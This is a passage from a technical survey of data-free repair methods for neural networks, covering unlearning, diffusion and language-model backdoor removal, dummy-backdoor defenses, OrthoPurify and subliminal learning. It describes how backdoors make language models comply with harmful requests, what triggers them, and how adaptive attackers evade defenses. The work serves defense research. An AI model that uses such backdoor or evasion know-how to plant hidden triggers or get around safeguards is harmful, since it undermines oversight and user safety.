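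The way DISCERN uses its samples may contribute to these failures. Because the samples enter after the backbone, they train only the classifier. The last stage of the backbone also changes, but only in response to the forgetting loss. DISCERN never refits the saved distributions, so after several deletions they may describe features that the backbone no longer produces.

### Borrowing the retain set

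A repairer with no saved statistics can use images from another source. Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta (2024) did this with a method called SCAR in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*. As Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues describe it, SCAR moves the features of each image to be forgotten towards the nearest wrong class. It measures nearness by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class spreads in each direction. It uses the borrowed images to restore the network's performance on everything else.

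Borrowed images usually belong to none of the network's classes, so the original network's outputs have to replace labels, as in distillation. But the original network still recognizes the class being removed, so if some borrowed images resemble that class, matching the original outputs works against the removal.

### Inventing the forget set

A company that must erase personal data without delay may have deleted the forget set before unlearning begins. Song and colleagues call this setting "few-shot zero-glance" because the repairer has a small part of the retain set and never sees the forget set. Their method, GFOES, trains a generator to produce substitutes for the deleted images.

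These substitutes are not meant to look like the forgotten class. They carry its label, but the original network should find that label very unlikely. Fine-tuning on them teaches the network to associate the label with irrelevant patterns, which disrupts what it had learned about the real class. The generator's loss is

$$L_G=\lambda\,\frac{1}{L_{\max}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\min}$$

L_max is the original network's loss on the generated images, given the forgotten label. To compute L_min, GFOES briefly fine-tunes the network on generated and retained images, then measures its loss on the retained ones. Minimising 1/L_max makes L_max large without letting it dominate, because an increase in L_max from 2 to 20 lowers 1/L_max only from 0.5 to 0.05. Training also adjusts λ, giving more weight to whichever of 1/L_max and L_min is larger.

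GFOES then fine-tunes the network in two phases. The erasure phase trains on generated and retained images at a high learning rate, and the recovery phase trains on only retained images at a low rate to repair the damage to the other classes. Song and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, but their tests on CIFAR-10 support using two rates. A high rate throughout made the network forget the class completely but left it with only 58.7% accuracy on the others. A low rate throughout preserved 88.2% accuracy on the other classes, but the network still recognised a third of the images it was meant to forget. Switching from high to low gave 87.5% accuracy on the other classes and zero on the forgotten one.

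With only 5% of the training data, GFOES removed one CIFAR-10 class completely, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 90.2% to 86.4%. A network trained from scratch on the same 5% reached 47.2%. When GFOES removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy on the other classes fell from 71.5% to 67.0%. GFOES also beat several methods that normally use the real images being forgotten, but those methods were at a disadvantage because Song and colleagues had to give them random noise instead.

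### Working from the network alone

Chundawat and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, proposed two methods that need no original images. Ahmed and colleagues summarise both. The first replaces each set with noise that it optimises against the fixed network:

$$N_f=\arg\max_N L(f_\theta(N),c_f),\qquad N_c=\arg\min_N L(f_\theta(N),c)$$

Here c_f is the class to forget and c is any class to keep. The noise N_f has a high loss for its label, as do the images that GFOES generates, and training on it disrupts the forgotten class. The noise N_c has a low loss and replaces the retained data. Finding N_c is a form of model inversion, so the noise may look nothing like the real class.

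The second method, gated knowledge transfer, distils the network into a new student, using images from a generator. A gate rejects any image to which the teacher T gives the forgotten class a probability above a small threshold ε. The student S therefore minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbf 1\{T(x;c_f)<\epsilon\}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\Big]$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, an image that the teacher considers 5% likely to show the forgotten class contributes nothing to training.

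When Song and colleagues ran gated transfer as a comparison, the student never recognised the forgotten classes, but its accuracy on the rest varied by dataset. After one class was removed, accuracy on the others fell from 92.2% to 87.4% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), from 90.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 71.5% to 46.2% on CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 run took about four hours, while their retraining took three. These figures come from a rival team, which may not have found the best settings for gated transfer.

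Both methods from Chundawat and colleagues can remove only whole classes. Someone who wants ten particular photographs removed has to supply them, because neither a class label nor noise can identify them.

### Relearning a forgotten class

In most of these results, success means low accuracy on the forgotten class. But a network can reach zero accuracy on that class by changing only its final classifier, while the backbone still separates the class from the others. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested for this by trying to make the network recognize the class again without using any images.

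Their test keeps the backbone fixed and draws random feature vectors from a standard normal distribution. The classifier assigns each vector to a class. For every retained class, the test keeps the vectors with the highest confidence, along with their labels. It also takes those with the lowest confidence, which probably lie near a boundary between classes, and relabels them as the forgotten class. It then trains only the classifier on both groups. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the relabelled vectors' contribution to a single training step raises the forgotten class's average score relative to another class j if

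$$\mu_S^\top\mu_E>|r_j|$$

Here μ_S is the mean of the relabelled vectors, μ_E is the mean feature vector of real images in the forgotten class, and r_j is an approximation error. The random vectors therefore need to point in roughly the right direction on average, but they don't have to resemble real features.

Recovery alone does not prove that the network retained information about the forgotten class, since features learned from cars may also separate trucks from other classes. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the same test on networks retrained without the forgotten class. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class before and after relearning, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks that each had one class removed.

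| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 → 32.7 | 0.0 → 46.7 | 0.0 → 39.4 |
| DELETE | 0.0 → 95.2 | 0.0 → 61.4 | 0.2 → 33.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 97.1 | 3.4 → 44.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 → 33.2 | 1.0 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 35.8 |
| SalUn | 8.4 → 80.9 | 0.0 → 35.7 | 0.0 → 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining, DELETE and SCRUB all gave zero accuracy on the forgotten class. After relearning, the DELETE networks recognised it about as well as before unlearning, while the SCRUB networks did no better than retrained ones. On CIFAR-100, however, SCRUB's forgotten classes also came back far more strongly than after retraining. Relearning reduced accuracy on the other classes too, by about four points for DELETE on CIFAR-10. To account for both effects, Dehghani and colleagues calculate a relearning score:

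$$RS=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

R_f is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the other classes, with accuracies expressed as fractions. The researchers treat only a score above that of the matching retrained network as evidence that something of the forgotten class remains. For DELETE on CIFAR-10, the score exceeded the retrained network's by as much as 0.75.

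A failed attempt to relearn a class does not prove that the class is gone. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes together, their test recovered nothing from the DELETE network. Another test, the Prototypical Relearning Attack, which uses five real images per class, restored its accuracy to 39.0%, compared with 8.2% for the retrained network.

Low accuracy on the deleted data is the wrong target when removing individual records, because a network retrained without them can still classify many of them correctly. In Ahmed and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the retrained classifier got 72% of the deleted images right. They therefore also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell deleted training images from images the network never saw. It was right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy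 Based Unlearning*, measure success by the average KL divergence between the outputs of the unlearned network and those of an ideal retrained one. They prove that their method does not increase this divergence if its statistical model of the retained data is good enough, but fitting that model requires both the forget set and the retain set.

The relearning test needs no data, but measuring recovery requires real images of the forgotten class, and training the comparison network requires the retain set. Without the retain set, a repairer who saw a class return to 40% accuracy could not tell whether the network had retained some knowledge of it, since the retrained networks reached 33% to 47%. Dehghani and colleagues did not include GFOES, DISCERN, gated transfer or the curvature estimate among their ten methods, so the zero accuracies reported for GFOES and gated transfer do not show whether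 accuracy on those classes would recover.

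## Generative models that produce their own repair data

Diffusion models generate images, and language models generate text. Both are trained to produce examples like those in their training sets, so a repairer can make a substitute set by running the model. With an image classifier, which returns only scores, the repairer has to search for images that produce the right scores, a process called inversion.

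This works only if the model's ordinary outputs are sound, so the fault must have no effect until something triggers it. Backdoors usually meet this condition because attackers want the model to seem normal. Other faults affect ordinary outputs. If a language model gives wrong medical advice, its samples will contain that advice. In unlearning, the samples may reproduce the data that the repairer wants to remove.

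### Removing a backdoor from a diffusion model

An attacker can backdoor a diffusion model so that it generates a specific image chosen by the attacker when the starting noise contains a trigger, such as a white square. The trigger is added to the noise because a model that generates images from noise has no input image to carry it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting and removing these backdoors.

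Their method relies on a distribution shift. Ordinary starting noise has a mean of zero at every pixel, and adding a trigger r moves the mean to r. For the backdoor to work, the model has to carry a shift related to r through the denoising steps until the attacker's image emerges. The networks in these models usually predict the noise in their input, so on ordinary starting noise their average output is close to zero. Elijah searches for a pattern τ that shifts this average in proportion to itself:

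$$\hat\tau=\arg\min_{\tau}\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)]-\lambda\tau\big\|$$

Here M_θ is the network's output at the first denoising step, ε is random noise, and λ is 0.5. A blank pattern would also satisfy the equation, but the search starts from a random one. Elijah then generates 16 images from noise with the pattern added. If the images are unusually alike and contain little noise, the model probably has a backdoor. Detection was close to 100% accurate on 151 clean models and 296 backdoored models, which covered three published attacks.

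To remove the backdoor, Elijah keeps a frozen copy M_f of the faulty model and minimises three terms:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big\|M_\theta(\epsilon+\hat\tau)-M_f(\epsilon)\big\|+\mathbb{E}\big\|M_\theta(\epsilon)-M_f(\epsilon)\big\|+L_{\text{dm}}$$

Both terms need only random noise. The first makes the model treat noise with the trigger as if the trigger were absent, and the second keeps the output on clean noise unchanged. The frozen copy is necessary because training could otherwise make the two outputs equal by changing the clean one. For example, if the model outputs 0 on clean noise and 5 on triggered noise, training could change the clean output to 5.

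The third term, L_dm, is the standard training loss of a diffusion model, and it needs images. When An and colleagues left it out, the real trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but their search found another pattern that still produced the attacker's image. Longer training might have removed that one too, at the risk of damaging the model's ordinary images. Fine-tuning with L_dm alone on 10% of the real training data left the attack success rate close to 100%.

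An and colleagues computed L_dm on either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images sampled from the backdoored model. The attack success rate fell by the same amount with both, and image quality changed similarly. This held for three combinations of trigger and target image, all planted with the same attack, BadDiff.

The samples are unlikely to contain the attacker's image because ordinary noise is very unlikely to resemble triggered noise. Suppose the trigger is an 8-by-8 square that adds 1 to each of 192 noise values. In ordinary noise, the sum of those values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 14. The trigger raises the mean to 192, which is almost 14 standard deviations higher, and ordinary noise will not reach that sum by chance. If the trigger were very small or faint, the samples would be more likely to contain the attacker's image.

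Across all attacks, Elijah reduced the attack success rate by 99% on average. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose by an average of 3%, and by 25% with two of the procedures used to generate images. An and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors that would resist Elijah, by adding Elijah's removal loss to the attacker's training or by starting the shift one step later, but neither backdoor worked even before repair.

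### Rehearsing old tasks on generated text

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to L_dm is rehearsal, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training data for a new one to prevent drawdown. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) replaces the old examples with generated ones. The method is meant for adding new tasks to a model, but a repair also has to preserve old behaviour.

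Self-synthesized rehearsal (SSR) has three steps:

1. Show the base model, as it was before any of the fine-tuning, two examples of an old task and let it write new ones in the same style.
2. Discard the base model's answers and let the latest model answer the new questions.
3. Sort the results into 20 clusters by similarity and keep those near the centre of each cluster.

The base model writes the questions because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt. The latest model writes the answers because, unlike the base model, it has learned the old tasks.

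Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b, a language model with seven billion weights, on sequences of five or ten tasks, such as question answering, summarisation and translation, with 2,000 training examples per task. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with reference answers. The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of training, then the average change in each task's score since the model learned it. The five-task figures are averages over three task orders.

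| Examples of old tasks | Five tasks | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 / −42.4 | 17.3 / −53.6 |
| 1% of the real data | 49.7 / −4.0 | 60.6 / −5.7 |
| 10% of the real data | 50.3 / −3.0 | 61.5 / −4.0 |
| SSR | 52.2 / −0.8 | 63.2 / −1.6 |
| All tasks trained together | 53.1 / – | 64.7 / – |

With SSR, the model kept almost all of its earlier ability and did slightly better than with a tenth of the real data. One possible reason is that the latest model's answers match what it already does, whereas training on the reference answers may change its behavior. Huang and colleagues also report that SSR preserved the general abilities of Alpaca-7b, a model that follows everyday instructions. After learning five new tasks with SSR, it did at least as well on tests of instruction following and general knowledge as it did with rehearsal on its original data.

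SSR used some original data in these experiments. The examples shown to the base model came from 1% of the real training set, or 20 per task. Huang and colleagues note that a person could write these examples instead, which requires knowing what the old tasks were. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) takes a related approach, reconstructing general instruction data from the base model and mixing it with examples from the new field.

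Like a faulty classifier's own labels, the latest model's answers also preserve any fault that affects them, so removing a fault takes other examples.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Elijah can reconstruct a trigger because the attack leaves a regular shift in the noise. A language model's trigger could be a word, a writing style or a type of sentence, so it is much harder to search for. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid the search in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They plant a backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to ignore that trigger, and measure whether the unknown backdoor disappears too.

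This could work if both backdoors use the same internal mechanism. To check, Iwahana and colleagues compared how triggers change a model's activations, the values inside its layers. If h_l(x) is the activation at layer l for prompt x, and g(x, t) is the same prompt with trigger t, the average change over a set D of prompts is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_l(g(x,t))-h_l(x)\big]$$

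The tested backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was still often 0.6 to 0.8.

This similarity may partly arise because both triggers lead to harmful text. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues produced a third set of harmful answers using an optimised string of characters that works without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three answers closely matched in meaning, the two backdoors were more similar to each other than either was to this attack. This small sample suggests that the backdoors share more than their outputs.

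The repair uses none of the original training data, but the defender has to supply 600 examples:

- 200 harmful requests with the dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and harmful answers;
- 200 harmful requests without the trigger, and refusals;
- 200 harmful requests with the dummy trigger, and refusals.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on the first two sets. The second set contains refusals because this kind of fine-tuning can weaken the model's general tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning on the third set then removes the dummy backdoor. Both stages use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. The two stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

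The table gives the percentage of harmful requests containing the unknown trigger that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse. For comparison, the third column gives results for plain fine-tuning on refusals, without a dummy backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | Before repair | Refusals only | Dummy planted | Dummy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 7.1 |
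| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 79.8 | 2.0 |

The test used 99 requests, so 1.0% is one request. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the helpfulness of the repaired model's ordinary answers slightly higher than before, at 5.2 to 5.4 out of 10. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, but Mistral-7B's rating fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Each figure comes from a single run.

The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does, though not what triggers it. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that adds an insult to the answer in the same training run as a backdoor for harmful requests. After they removed the dummy, the other backdoor still worked much of the time. Its attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% for Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% for Qwen, and stayed at about 83% for Mistral. A defender who does not know the backdoor's purpose could plant several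 dummies, but they could not cover every way a generative model can misbehave. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test an attacker who deliberately makes the backdoor's activation changes unlike those of a likely dummy.

### Using an earlier version of the model

If a fault entered during fine-tuning and the original weights are still public, the difference between the two sets of weights contains the fault, and a few clean examples can help to find it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, apply this idea to models that answer questions about images. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In their main experiments, they planted backdoors in the adapter, so that an image with a trigger made the model output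 a fixed sentence.

The method, OrthoPurify, subtracts the public weights from the suspicious ones to get the update ΔW for each weight matrix. It splits each update into rank components, as in Clean & Compact, and takes the input patterns of the ten strongest. It then fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get a reference update, and extracts the ten strongest patterns from it in the same way.

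If the columns of V_bd and V_ref are the two sets of patterns, the angles θ_i between them come from another decomposition of the same kind:

$$V_{\text{bd}}^{\top}V_{\text{ref}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^{\top}$$

An angle near 0° means that both updates use the same direction, and one near 90° means that the reference hardly uses it. In a comparison that took the five strongest patterns, most angles were below 30°, but for each of six attacks one was above 70°. OrthoPurify collects the directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D and removes them from the update:

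$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

Suppose the suspicious update makes one output respond to the first input and another respond to the second, while the reference update uses the first and third inputs. The angles are 0° and 90°. OrthoPurify removes the response to the second input and leaves the response to the first unchanged.

The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. But when Yang and colleagues instead removed the same number of directions chosen at random from the ten, the average success rate in captioning was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack.

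Yang and colleagues then tested whether the clean examples have to match the original fine-tuning data. The backdoored models had learned to caption photographs from COCO. As the reference, they tried photographs from another collection, Flickr30k, then COCO photographs with captions cut from about ten words to four, and then a different task, VQAv2, which has questions with answers of one to three words. The backdoor disappeared every time. The table gives scores on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, for two attacks. BadNet replaces the whole caption with the attacker's sentence, and TrojVLM inserts the sentence into an otherwise normal caption.

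| Clean examples for the reference | BadNet | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| COCO | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| COCO with short captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2 | 119.3 | 108.6 |

Mismatched examples therefore affected the quality of the captions but not the removal. With a poorer reference, OrthoPurify may classify more of the directions used in ordinary captioning as foreign and remove them too. All of these sources contain everyday photographs, so the test does not cover a larger mismatch, such as using them to repair a model for medical scans.

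An attacker who knows the method can defeat its default setting. Yang and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty on any part of the update outside the reference's directions. With the threshold at 50°, several of these backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° removed them all with little loss of caption quality. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that the default has failed, and would have to choose the lower threshold as a precaution. OrthoPurify also can't remove a fault that was already in the public weights, because subtracting those weights leaves the fault out of the update.

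### When clean-looking text passes on a trait

Research on *subliminal learning* shows that generated data can look sound and still carry a trait of the model that produced it. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the trait and answered a question about its favourite animal with enthusiasm for cats.

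Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. They also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

A small calculation shows why it could matter whether the student and teacher start from the same weights. Suppose a model's output is w·x, the shared starting weights are w₀, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher to w₀ + Δ. The student starts at w₀ and takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to match the teacher's output on some input x. Its weights change by η(Δ·x)x, and the product of this change with Δ is

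$$\eta\,(\Delta\cdot x)^2\;\ge\;0$$

The step can never move the student away from the trait, whatever the input is about. With w₀ = (1, 0), Δ = (0, 1), x = (2, 1) and η = 0.1, the student moves from w₀ to (1.2, 0.1), so its second weight rises towards the teacher's. If the student starts at (3, 0) instead, it moves to (2.4, −0.3), and its second weight moves away from the teacher's. A deep network behaves approximately like this linear model when the changes are small, but the calculation does not show that a trait will become strong enough to notice.

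A model under repair is in much the same position as the student with shared weights. Suppose the repair has moved its weights from the faulty w₀ + Δ back to w₀. If the repairer also trains it on text that the faulty version generated, to preserve its other abilities, each training step can pull it back towards the fault. Checking the text for signs of the fault would be as ineffective as searching the numbers for references to cats.

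Unlike in a backdoor repair, the prompt in this experiment kept the teacher's trait active while the teacher wrote the numbers. An untriggered backdoor is inactive during sampling, and in An and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model's own images did not bring the backdoor back. However, image classifiers have passed backdoors to students through their outputs on inputs with no added trigger. A fault that is active during sampling but leaves no visible sign in the samples is therefore a greater risk than an inactive one.

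The fine-tuning method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which both SSR and the main dummy-backdoor experiments use. If that is right, updating all the weights might avoid the problem. Iwahana and colleagues fully fine-tuned a smaller model, which also reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate, to between 2% and 6%.

If a version of the model from before the fault still exists, it is safer to generate the text with that version, including the answers, which SSR takes from the latest model.

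## How repairs fare when the substitute data differ from the original

A substitute set can be free of the fault and still spoil a repair, because it differs from the data that the network will classify afterwards. To define the differences, let P(x, y) be the probability of an image x with correct class y in the original data, and let Q(x, y) be the probability of an image x with label y in the substitute set. They can differ in four ways:

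- Appearance: images of the same class look different, so Q(x|y) ≠ P(x|y). For example, a hospital may borrow scans from another make of machine.
- Class coverage: the classes occur in different proportions, so Q(y) ≠ P(y). In the worst case, a class that the network must still recognise is missing.
- Wrong labels: the same image gets a different class, so Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). This happens when the faulty network supplies the labels.
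- Generator artefacts: a generator leaves blur or a repeated texture in all its images. This is a difference in appearance, but because every image shares it, a repaired network may come to depend on it.

Real substitute datasets often differ from the original data in several ways at once. The Chinese traffic signs that Chen and colleagues used looked different from the original German ones, did not match the German classes, and were labeled by the backdoored network.

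The two-weight classifier from the first section shows how the outcome depends on the difference. It has weights w = (1, 0), and the repair must change the score of (1, 2) to −1 while (1, 1) keeps its score of 1. Suppose the repairer has lost (1, 1) and uses a stand-in (1, s) that must keep a score of 1. The conditions are w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 and w₁ + sw₂ = 1, and after the repair the real input (1, 1) has a score of

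$$\frac{s}{2-s}$$

With the stand-in (1, 0.9), the repaired weights are about (2.64, −1.82), and the classifier still gets the real input right, with a score of 0.82. With (1, −1), the weights are about (0.33, −0.67), and it gets the real input wrong, with a score of −0.33. Any stand-in (1, s) with s between 0 and 2 preserves the right answer. However, the original classifier gives (1, s) a score of 1 for every value of s, so its outputs can't help the repairer choose one.

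A wrong label can do more damage than a poor substitute input. If the repairer still has (1, 1) but labels it −1, the repaired weights are (−1, 0), and the classifier reverses all its previous predictions.

### A comparison of five kinds of data

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, repaired backdoored networks with five kinds of substitute set. They trained each network on 95% of a dataset, after poisoning a tenth of the images, and held back the other 5%. Every substitute set was 5% of the size of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The five kinds were:

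- seen images, which are clean images from the network's own training data;
- reserved images, which are the real images held back from training;
- images with altered brightness, a change that the training had deliberately left out;
- synthetic images from generative models;
- external images, which are ImageNet photographs reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

The seen images are a best case, because Wei and colleagues knew which training images were poisoned. They used external images only for CIFAR-10, and chose them using the procedure that produced CINIC-10, an earlier collection of ImageNet pictures sorted into CIFAR-10's ten classes. The external images therefore differ from CIFAR-10's mainly in appearance. For the synthetic images, they cite a diffusion model and BigGAN, a large GAN, but do not state in the main text what data these generators were trained on. If the generators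 were trained on CIFAR-10, someone without the original data could not make an equally good set.

The study covered seven attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the trigger that differs for each input, a sine-wave pattern (SIG), a smooth low-frequency pattern, and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. It also covered seven repair methods. Plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation and Adversarial Neuron Pruning have appeared in earlier sections. The other four work as follows:

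- FT-SAM fine-tunes the network but computes each update at slightly worsened weights, so that training ends where small weight changes do little harm.
- Feature Shift Tuning (FST) fine-tunes the network while pushing the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values.
- Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) searches for perturbations that fool both the original and the repaired network, then trains the network to ignore them.
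- Neural Polarizer (NPD) inserts a small trainable layer that filters out the trigger's features.

The table gives results for six of the methods against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Repair | Reserved | Brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7 / 1.9 | 88.2 / 1.6 | 86.2 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 1.7 |
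| FT-SAM | 90.2 / 1.2 | 89.7 / 1.6 | 87.8 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 0.8 |
| FST | 86.5 / 0.2 | 86.3 / 0.5 | 85.0 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 0.3 |
| SAU | 86.8 / 0.7 | 87.6 / 1.7 | 88.5 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 0.8 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.0 / 1.3 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 0.0 |
| NPD | 87.9 / 0.2 | 87.6 / 0.4 | 87.3 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 0.1 |

The backdoor almost disappeared in every case, so the choice of data mattered mainly for accuracy. Average accuracy was half a point lower with brightness-altered images than with reserved images, one point lower with synthetic images, and eight points lower with external images. The external images had the right classes, so a difference in appearance alone can evidently reduce accuracy this much. Seen images, which are not in the table, gave the highest accuracy with every repair method.

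Wei and colleagues conclude that methods that change few of the network's weights are slightly less sensitive to the data. NPD fits this conclusion well, since its accuracy was only 3.5 points lower with external images than with reserved ones, compared with 12.3 points lower for plain fine-tuning. The difference between pruning and fine-tuning is less clear, since Adversarial Neuron Pruning lost 6.3 points and SAU, which fine-tunes the network, lost 6.9.

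The damage was much greater on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After FT-SAM with synthetic images, clean accuracy was 15.4% for BadNets, 18.6% for Blend and 22.0% for the trigger that differs for each input. The paper's main tables do not list accuracy before repair, but an adjusted version of the same synthetic images, described below, gave 39.6% for BadNets. The unadjusted images therefore caused a drop of at least 24 points for BadNets, unless fine-tuning on the adjusted images raised accuracy above its original level. One likely reason for the damage is that a 5% set has only 25 images per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10.

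The 0.04% attack success rate for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence of a good repair, because a repair that destroys most of a network's accuracy usually destroys the backdoor too. A network that guessed at random among 200 classes would choose the attacker's class only 0.5% of the time.

### Why unfamiliar data can help to erase a backdoor

Wei and colleagues found that repairing a network with images it had not seen in training sometimes removed a backdoor better than using images it had seen. The clearest case was plain fine-tuning against the Blend attack. They attribute this to unfamiliar images pushing the weights further from their backdoored starting point.

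Fine-tuning on familiar images can leave the backdoor in place because it can change the weights very little. For the two-class classifiers in earlier sections, the gradient of the loss on an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence in the right class. If that confidence is 99% on a familiar image and 60% on an unfamiliar one of the same size, the unfamiliar image moves the weights 40 times as far in one gradient step.

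Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign classifiers on real images held back from training. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.4%, but the attack success rate was still 52.4%. One of the attacks, Blend, still succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers also measured how well the backdoor worked at points along a continuous path from a backdoored network to its fine-tuned version. They concluded that the backdoor weakens as the distance from the backdoored network grows.

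Their own method, D3, increases the distance directly. It minimises

$$-\,d(\theta,\theta_0)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{cls}}-\epsilon\big)$$

Here d is the distance between the current weights of the final layer and their backdoored values θ₀, and L_cls is the classification loss on clean examples. The second term is zero as long as the loss stays below ε. With ε = 0.1, typical confidence in the right class can fall to about 90% before the term becomes positive. D3 also keeps the overall size of the selected weights fixed, since otherwise it could increase the distance just by making them larger.

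On CIFAR-10, D3 reduced Blend's attack success rate to 0.2%, with accuracy at 92.3% after the repair. On Tiny ImageNet with a vision transformer, it reduced BadNets' attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. These results suggest that someone with well-matched data does not need unfamiliar images to change the network's weights. Unfamiliar images also change the weights without providing reliable information about what the network should preserve, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

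In Chen and colleagues' experiments, images borrowed from another dataset removed backdoors much less reliably than real CIFAR-10 images. They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with all of STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, using labels from the backdoored network. After repair with I-BAU, accuracy over nine attacks averaged 48% and the attack success rate 16%, compared with 85% and 7% for real CIFAR-10 images. For WaNet and Blend, accuracy stayed at 84% to 85%, but the attacks still succeeded 32% and 71% of the time. For two other attacks, the success rate fell to zero, but accuracy fell to 11%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

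Two methods that reconstruct a trigger failed more consistently with the same data. The table gives averages over six attacks, again with clean accuracy before attack success rate. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse that restricts the trigger's shape more.

| Repair | Real CIFAR-10 images | STL-10 used directly | FRED's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88.8 / 16.4 | 79.7 / 70.2 | 88.1 / 14.9 |
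| TABOR | 89.5 / 18.1 | 83.3 / 74.6 | 88.0 / 14.9 |

With STL-10, both methods lowered accuracy but left most of the backdoors in place. This limits how far Wei and colleagues' low attack success rates apply. In their main comparison, the image labels did not come from the backdoored network, and most of the repairs did not have to reconstruct one particular trigger. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and neither study tests them separately.

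Labels from the old network can also help. Pang and colleagues distilled networks on the same number of unrelated photographs, and the students were about 91% accurate, compared with 76.4% for plain fine-tuning on external images. However, more of the backdoor survived in the students. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and attacks.

A larger substitute set does not always help. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of images per traffic-sign class from 1 to 30, results with real images and with FRED's images improved up to about 20 per class and then levelled off. With pixel-inverted images, accuracy fell considerably as the set grew.

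### Adjusting the images to fit the network

To reduce the loss of accuracy, Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration (GIC), which changes the substitute images before the repair. It searches for a transformation g that lowers the backdoored network's loss on them:

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|g(x_i)-x_i\|_p\le\delta$$

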